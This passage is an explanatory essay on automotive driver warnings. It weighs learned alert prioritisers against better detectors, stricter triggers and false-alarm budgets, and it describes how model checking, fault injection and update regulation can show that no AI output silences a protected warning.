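The lane-departure figures make this argument surprisingly strong. Suppose that a filter had raised the share of cars with the warning on from 51 to 87 per cent, and that drivers who get a warning respond equally well in both cases. In 1,000 emergencies, the unfiltered system would warn 510 drivers. A filter that wrongly suppressed 5 per cent of true warnings would warn about 827 (870 × 0.95). It would have to suppress more than about 41 per cent of them to warn fewer drivers than the unfiltered system.

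Real crash data suggest that drivers lose some protection when they switch warnings off. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports that lane-departure warning reduced relevant crashes by 11 per cent and those with injuries by 21 per cent. The researcher, Jessica Cicchino, estimated that the benefit would have matched the larger effects in earlier studies if drivers had always kept the system on. No filter would have helped every driver, though, because in 34 per cent of 631 lane-drift crashes that the institute examined, the driver was physically incapacitated.

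The argument is much weaker for collision warnings. In 2016, 93 per cent of drivers kept front crash prevention on. Even if a filter led all the others to switch it on, it would do more harm than good once it suppressed more than 7 per cent of true warnings. Filtering should bring even less benefit in the United States, where a switch solely for automatic braking is banned.

The critic has a stronger argument when drivers keep the warning on but ignore it. Suppose drivers act on 60 per cent of collision warnings when 9 per cent of the warnings are true, and on 80 per cent when about half are. The first detector in the table at the start catches 99 of 100 hazards, so drivers act on 59. The last one catches only 90, but drivers act on 72. These response rates are invented, but drivers would act on more hazards with the filter whenever it raised the response rate by more than a tenth.

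The critic is right that the design with the most warnings is not always the safest, but this does not mean that a learned prioritiser should filter them. The lane-departure figures improved without one, through vibration, steering assistance and less accessible switches. Lees and Lee's results also suggest that drivers tolerate nuisance alerts they can understand, at least for half an hour, so the case for filtering is strongest for false alarms. These are detection errors, which the maker can correct at the detector.

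It is also hard to prove that a filter in the prioritiser rarely suppresses true warnings. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it suppresses fewer than 1 per cent of them, a maker needs about 300 emergencies in which it suppresses no warnings. A large company could collect those for one fixed model, but not for a filter that adapts to each driver, because no driver has that many emergencies in a lifetime.

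A filter can also change what drivers infer when no warning sounds. Lees and Lee distinguish *compliance*, the willingness to respond to a warning, from *reliance*, the willingness to depend on the system to point out threats. Drivers who get few false alarms may comply more readily, but they may also come to assume that no warning means no danger. Suppressing a true warning then does them more harm than it would do to drivers who trusted the system less.

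### Better detectors

On the bend where a row of parked cars triggers a collision alert every morning, a prioritiser might learn that the driver ignores the alert. A better detector would use the curve of the road and the steering angle to calculate that the car will miss the parked cars. It would then give no alert for them but still warn about a car stopped in the lane.

The improved detector may itself be a learned model, and it too withholds some alerts that the old one would have given, so there is some truth in the objection that this only changes the label. But what a model learns from and how its maker tests it matter more than whether it is learned. A detector learns from whether there was an obstacle in the car's path, and its makers can test one fixed version on recorded emergencies before release, whereas the prioritiser in the example learns from whether a particular driver paid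 attention.

If a maker trained a filter on real hazards, froze it before release and developed it to the same integrity level as the collision warning, the filter would be part of a detector. There would be no safety reason to forbid it.

Improving a detector also takes time and money, and a car already on the road may lack the sensor that a better detector needs. The maker can instead change the conditions that trigger the warning.

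### Stricter triggers

A stricter trigger gives fewer false alarms but misses more hazards or warns later. Its advantage over a learned filter is that engineers can state the rule and drivers can learn it.

Cox and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of drivers would accept an audible warning at 10 mph over the speed limit, but only 30 per cent would accept one at 1 to 2 mph over. They suggest a percentage threshold, such as warning drivers who have exceeded the limit by 11 per cent for 10 seconds. This would allow almost 8 mph extra on a 70 mph road but less than 3 mph on a 25 mph street, where pedestrians are more common. They also describe the cascading alerts permitted in the EU, which start with a visual signal and add a sound if the driver does not slow down.

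Waiting 10 seconds to warn the driver is reasonable for speeding but useless for a collision three seconds away. A stricter trigger for collision warnings might require two consecutive radar readings instead of one, which adds a delay of perhaps a tenth of a second. The maker has to fit that delay within the warning deadline.

### A false-alarm budget

A maker can choose the trigger systematically by setting a *false-alarm budget*. It fixes the highest false-alarm rate that drivers should have to tolerate, then finds the trigger that catches the most hazards within that limit. Statisticians call this a Neyman–Pearson test. The detector calculates a likelihood ratio Λ, which is how much more probable the sensor readings are if there is a hazard than if there is none, and warns when

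Λ ≥ γ(α).

α is the permitted false-alarm rate, and γ is the threshold that keeps the system within that rate. If a car assesses 100 situations an hour and the maker allows one false collision warning in 50 hours, α is 1 in 5,000, or 0.02 per cent. Unlike the cost threshold described earlier, this method does not require anyone to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed hazard.

In the preprint *Evidence of Absence*, Xu and Sankar (2026) apply the method to a system that listens for vehicles hidden behind a corner. They had 42 recordings of a hidden vehicle approaching a junction and 41 without a hazard, and set the thresholds on recordings they did not use for the test.

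| System | Hidden vehicles detected | False alarms per hour | Average warning before the vehicle came into view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier acoustic detector | 100% | 350 | 2.3 s |
| Same detector, requiring a sustained signal | 88% | 185 | 1.9 s |
| Budget of 2% | 88% | 107 | 1.7 s |
| Budget of 5% | 93% | 262 | 2.2 s |

With the 2 per cent budget, the system detected as many vehicles as the sustained-signal version and raised 42 per cent fewer false alarms. It still raised 107 false alarms an hour, or one every 34 seconds, which is more than any driver would tolerate. That rate is a rough estimate (95 per cent interval 19 to 214) because the recordings without a hazard totalled only about six minutes. When the car with the microphones was moving, detection at the same budget fell to 29 per cent. The preprint shows how to apply a budget, but the detector is far from ready for use on the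 road.

A maker that sets a false-alarm budget must also set a minimum hit rate for the emergencies that matter most, because a detector that never warns would meet any budget. The maker must apply the budget when designing the trigger, not as a quota while the car is in use. Under a quota, a car that had used up its false alarms for the week would stay silent even in an emergency.

If bad weather such as fog triples the false-alarm rate, a system that tightened its threshold to stay within the false-alarm budget would miss more hazards just when the driver could see least. It is safer to keep the threshold and accept more false alarms, up to the point where the system has to report itself unavailable. If no threshold satisfies both the budget and the minimum hit rate in ordinary weather, the car needs a better detector, and a prioritiser should not hide that by filtering the detector's output.

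## Testing that no AI output can silence a warning

A maker that has separated its protected warnings from the learned prioritiser still has to prove that the car presents each triggered protected warning by its deadline, whatever the prioritiser outputs. The proof has to cover late, malformed and contradictory output, as well as no output at all.

### Replacing the model with an adversary

It is very hard to prove that a prioritiser ranks alerts well. Someone would have to define a good ranking for every traffic situation, then show that a trained network produces it on roads nobody has recorded.

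Engineers don't need to define a good ranking to prove that protected warnings reach the driver. In the analysis, they can replace the model with an *adversary*, an imaginary component that may output anything at any time. If the driver gets the warning whatever the adversary outputs, the driver also gets it with any real prioritiser, because the adversary could have produced the same output. The proof therefore still holds after the model is retrained.

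*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for the Simplex variant described earlier. In the case study of groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks occasionally output unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Runtime checks also removed the need to verify the backup controller in advance.

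A warning system can use a simpler method, because its backup is a stored tone that engineers can verify completely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought, in which engineers verify the monitor, the backup and the switching logic so that the complex controller doesn't need its own certificate.

Testing with an adversary is harsher than most analyses of model error. Ranjbar and colleagues, for example, calculate every state a vehicle could reach if a network's estimates are wrong by up to a set amount. Someone has to justify that amount, and it is unclear what it would mean for a prioritiser that outputs −1 instead of a collision tone. An adversarial test needs no such limit. However, the proof does not show whether the prioritiser is useful, since a car could pass and still hold back a puncture message for an hour.

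### A small model check

A *model checker* is a program that explores every state a simplified design can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a requirement. The example design has one protected warning, a collision tone that must start within 250 milliseconds of the trigger. Time advances in 50-millisecond steps, so the tone must start by step 5.

At each step, the adversary plays a sound, cancels a sound, changes a volume or does nothing. It produces late output by doing nothing and then playing a sound some steps later, and contradictory output by playing a sound and then cancelling it. A malformed message might have any of the four effects, so the program tries them all.

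The design follows three rules:

1. When the trigger appears, the monitor starts a timer and sends the tone to a mixer input that the prioritiser cannot write to.
2. The mixer plays that input at full volume and mutes the others. The tone starts one step later.
3. If the loudspeaker carries no collision tone at step 4, the monitor switches on a separate backup sounder, which starts one step later.

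The model also allows for a dead amplifier. The model's state consists of the trigger (present or absent), the timer (0 to 5), the amplifier (working or dead) and what the driver hears (silence, the collision tone or another sound). That makes at most 2 × 6 × 2 × 3 = 72 states. The adversary has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences in five steps, but many lead to the same state, so the program never has to examine more than 72 states however long the drive lasts.

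The tone starts at step 1 if the amplifier works, and the backup starts at step 5 if it doesn't. The rules that start the tone don't use the adversary's choices, so the adversary cannot change either result and the design passes.

Now suppose that the monitor and the prioritiser both write to one audio queue, and that there is no backup sounder. The queue has room for four sounds, plays them in order of arrival and keeps each one's place until it has finished. The model checker reports this failure:

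| Time from trigger | Prioritiser | Monitor | Driver hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 ms | Adds four one-second chimes | No trigger yet | Nothing |
| 0 | Nothing | Requests the tone, but the queue is full | First chime |
| 50 to 200 ms | Nothing | Repeats the request without success | First chime |
| 250 ms | Nothing | Deadline passes | First chime |

An engineer might fix this by letting the monitor's tone jump to the front of the queue and interrupt the chime. The model checker then finds another failure, in which the prioritiser cancels everything in the queue at every step, just after the monitor adds the tone. A well-trained model is unlikely to do that five times in a row, but a program stuck in a loop could. Giving the monitor its own mixer input removes both failures.

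A less obvious failure of a checker in series is that the monitor may stop its timer when the prioritiser starts the tone at step 3, after which the prioritiser can cancel the tone at step 4. The model checker finds this failure only if the requirement includes the minimum duration from the temporal-logic formula.

Real systems have many more states. Ten independent warnings with 72 states each have 72¹⁰ combinations, nearly four quintillion. Engineers can keep the problem manageable by dividing it. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines Simplex with *assume-guarantee contracts*, in which each component guarantees a result provided that its neighbours meet stated conditions. The monitor might guarantee a request within 50 milliseconds of a valid trigger. The mixer might guarantee a tone within 100 milliseconds of that request, provided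 that nothing else can write to the protected input. Engineers check each contract separately, then check that the contracts together meet the 250-millisecond limit.

### Breaking the real system on purpose

The adversary in the model can only send messages to the mixer. A real prioritiser on a shared computer might also overwrite the monitor's memory or occupy its processor. Testers use *fault injection* to check for such interference. They cause faults on the production hardware, trigger a protected warning and measure what reaches the driver.

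| Fault | How testers cause it | A design error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped AI process | Kill or freeze the prioritiser before and after the trigger | The monitor waits for a reply |
| Flooded alert queue | Send thousands of ordinary alerts a second | The trigger shares a queue with them |
| Exhausted memory | Let the prioritiser claim all the memory it can | The monitor requests memory only when it needs to play the tone |
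| Corrupted configuration | Change bits in the protected list, or load an empty list | The monitor accepts a list without checking its signature |
| Delayed messages | Hold back the trigger or the prioritiser's output | The monitor ignores the time stamp |

If the tester delays the trigger by more than the time limit, no monitor can meet the deadline, so the correct result is a telltale showing that collision warning is unavailable.

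A fault's effect depends on when it occurs as well as on its type. A prioritiser that freezes while it has exclusive use of the audio device may block the warning tone, but the same freeze a few milliseconds earlier would do no harm. Testers should therefore repeat each fault at many points before and after the trigger, and combine faults that could plausibly occur together.

Separate hardware removes some of the ways an AI prioritiser could silence a warning. *S3A* (2012) describes a form of Simplex that puts the safety controller and the switching logic on a different chip from the complex controller. This protects the monitor if the prioritiser runs out of memory, but the other tests are still necessary.

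The maker should measure the test results with a microphone and a camera in the cabin instead of relying on the car's own log.

*Missed protected warnings* are triggers after which the warning did not appear at full strength by its deadline. *Worst-case delay* is the longest time from trigger to presentation. An average would hide a single late warning, because 999 warnings at 80 milliseconds and one at 900 average only 81. The longest delay observed may not be the longest possible, so engineers also need to add up the maximum time each step can take.

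*Forced presentations* are warnings that the monitor had to give because the normal path did not. The driver still got them, but if their rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 50 after an update, something in the normal path has broken. *False forced presentations* are warnings that the monitor gave without a trigger. Testers should report these too, because a count of missed warnings would not reveal a monitor that sounded the tone constantly. They should be counted per hour of driving, including many hours with no hazard.

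### What a clean test record supports

Suppose the warning arrives on time in all n trials. If each trial had the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten seconds each on a test bench, these take about 83 hours. If testers divide the trials equally among five faults, each fault gets 6,000, which supports a bound of only 1 in 2,000 for that fault. If a trial fails and testers fix the cause, they have to restart the count because the software has changed.

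Road testing is much slower. At one collision warning per 100 miles, the rate in the US field test described earlier, collecting 30,000 warnings would take about 3 million miles of driving. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example SOTIF target for another function of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. Showing that a system meets this target with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 million kilometres without an event.

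Road tests also support less than their number of trials suggests, because results from the same car tend to be alike. If each car contributes m warnings and the correlation between results from one car is ρ, the effective number of independent trials is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 30 cars, 1,000 warnings each and a correlation of 0.1 between warnings in the same car, the 30,000 warnings provide as much information as about 297 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1 per cent, a hundred times higher than if all 30,000 were independent.

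Bench trials can have the same weakness. Replaying one recording 30,000 times mostly tests small variations in timing, because the monitor is deterministic. Testers need to vary the speed, temperature, start-up state and mix of competing alerts. Tesla's seat-belt chime failed only after a driver left the car while the chime was sounding, so 30,000 ordinary starts could have missed the error. A model checker could have found that sequence if its model included the driver leaving and the stored record of the warning.

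### Changes after sale

A car that has passed every test can later receive different software over the air. UN Regulation 156 governs how manufacturers manage such updates in countries that apply it. Its original text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, defines a software update to include changes to configuration parameters. Sending cars a shorter list of protected warnings would therefore count as an update, even if the code did not change.

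Vehicle makers need a process to assess whether a software update affects an approved system, whether it adds, alters or disables functions, and whether existing test results still cover the vehicle. They must also identify which other systems depend on the updated one, and record that the update has passed verification and validation. The UK's approval authority audits these processes and interviews staff, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

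Amendments to UN Regulation No. 156 have bound the countries that apply it since 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU N° 156* (2026). They update the provisions on identification numbers for approved software, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) would add software provisions to the regulations for individual functions, including lane-departure warning and emergency braking. Makers would have to tell the approval testers which hardware and software influence performance. A maker with a separate mixer input and a model check would have good grounds for leaving the prioritiser off that list for collision warnings.

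The original definition also describes an update as a "package". It is unclear whether this covers a prioritiser that changes by learning from its driver, without receiving a package. The adversary proof does cover such a prioritiser, but nobody will have tested how the one in a particular car has learned to rank unprotected alerts.

After a failed over-the-air update, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. For a monitor, restoring the previous version is much better, because a car without its monitor is safe only while parked. But an attacker might also use this ability to restore an older version with a shorter list of protected warnings. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) includes preventing such rollbacks among its security goals. A maker can allow recovery and still prevent this attack by letting the vehicle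 return only to the version that was running when the failed installation began.

The same paper requires update steps to follow the correct order, which matters when a task moves between components. Suppose the new monitor takes over playing the lane-change tone from the prioritiser. If the new prioritiser is installed first, neither component plays the tone until the monitor's update is installed. If the new monitor is installed first, the driver may briefly hear two tones.

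Retraining the prioritiser invalidates some of the fault-injection results but not the model check. A larger network may use more memory and processor time, so testers should repeat the tests of those resources. Adding a warning to the protected list requires a model check of its deadline and its conflicts with other warnings. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) deals with selecting and prioritising tests for updates, which saves time when running the full set takes days. Testers should not select tests based only on which code has changed, because a changed program can slow down an unchanged one.

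### The safety argument

A safety argument links each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. In this short example for the separate-input design, the top claim is that no output of the prioritiser can stop a triggered protected warning from being presented by its deadline.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Change that reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed rules present the warning whatever the prioritiser outputs | Model check | The code matches the model | New monitor or mixer software |
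| The prioritiser cannot interfere by another route | Fault injection and a review of shared resources | The review found every shared resource | New prioritiser, operating system or chip |
| The hardware meets the deadline | Timing analysis and bench trials | Each step takes at most 50 ms | Any software that shares the processor |
| The list contains every warning that needs protection | Legal review and hazard analysis | The maker knows where the car will be sold | New law, market or vehicle function |

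ISO 26262 requires the maker to show that each part meets its safety requirements at the assigned ASIL, but not that the prioritiser ranks alerts well. The independence requirements described earlier apply to the second row.

A maker might argue that a prioritiser that cannot control protected warnings falls outside ISO/PAS 8800, because BSI's scope text limits the standard to safety-related systems. The maker would also have to show that the prioritiser cannot cause harm through the alerts it does control, such as the puncture message. Where the standard applies, Abbaspour and colleagues report that it calls for an assurance argument, monitoring during use and re-approval of any modified AI system before release. A retrained prioritiser could therefore need re-approval even though the model check still holds.

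Monitoring during use can also test the assumptions in the table, because the monitor can log how long each of its steps takes. If a customer's car records steps of 70 milliseconds instead of 50, a backup sounder due at step 5 could start after 350 milliseconds instead of 250. The model check would still pass, but it would no longer describe that car, and the maker would have to correct the timing before relying on the argument again.
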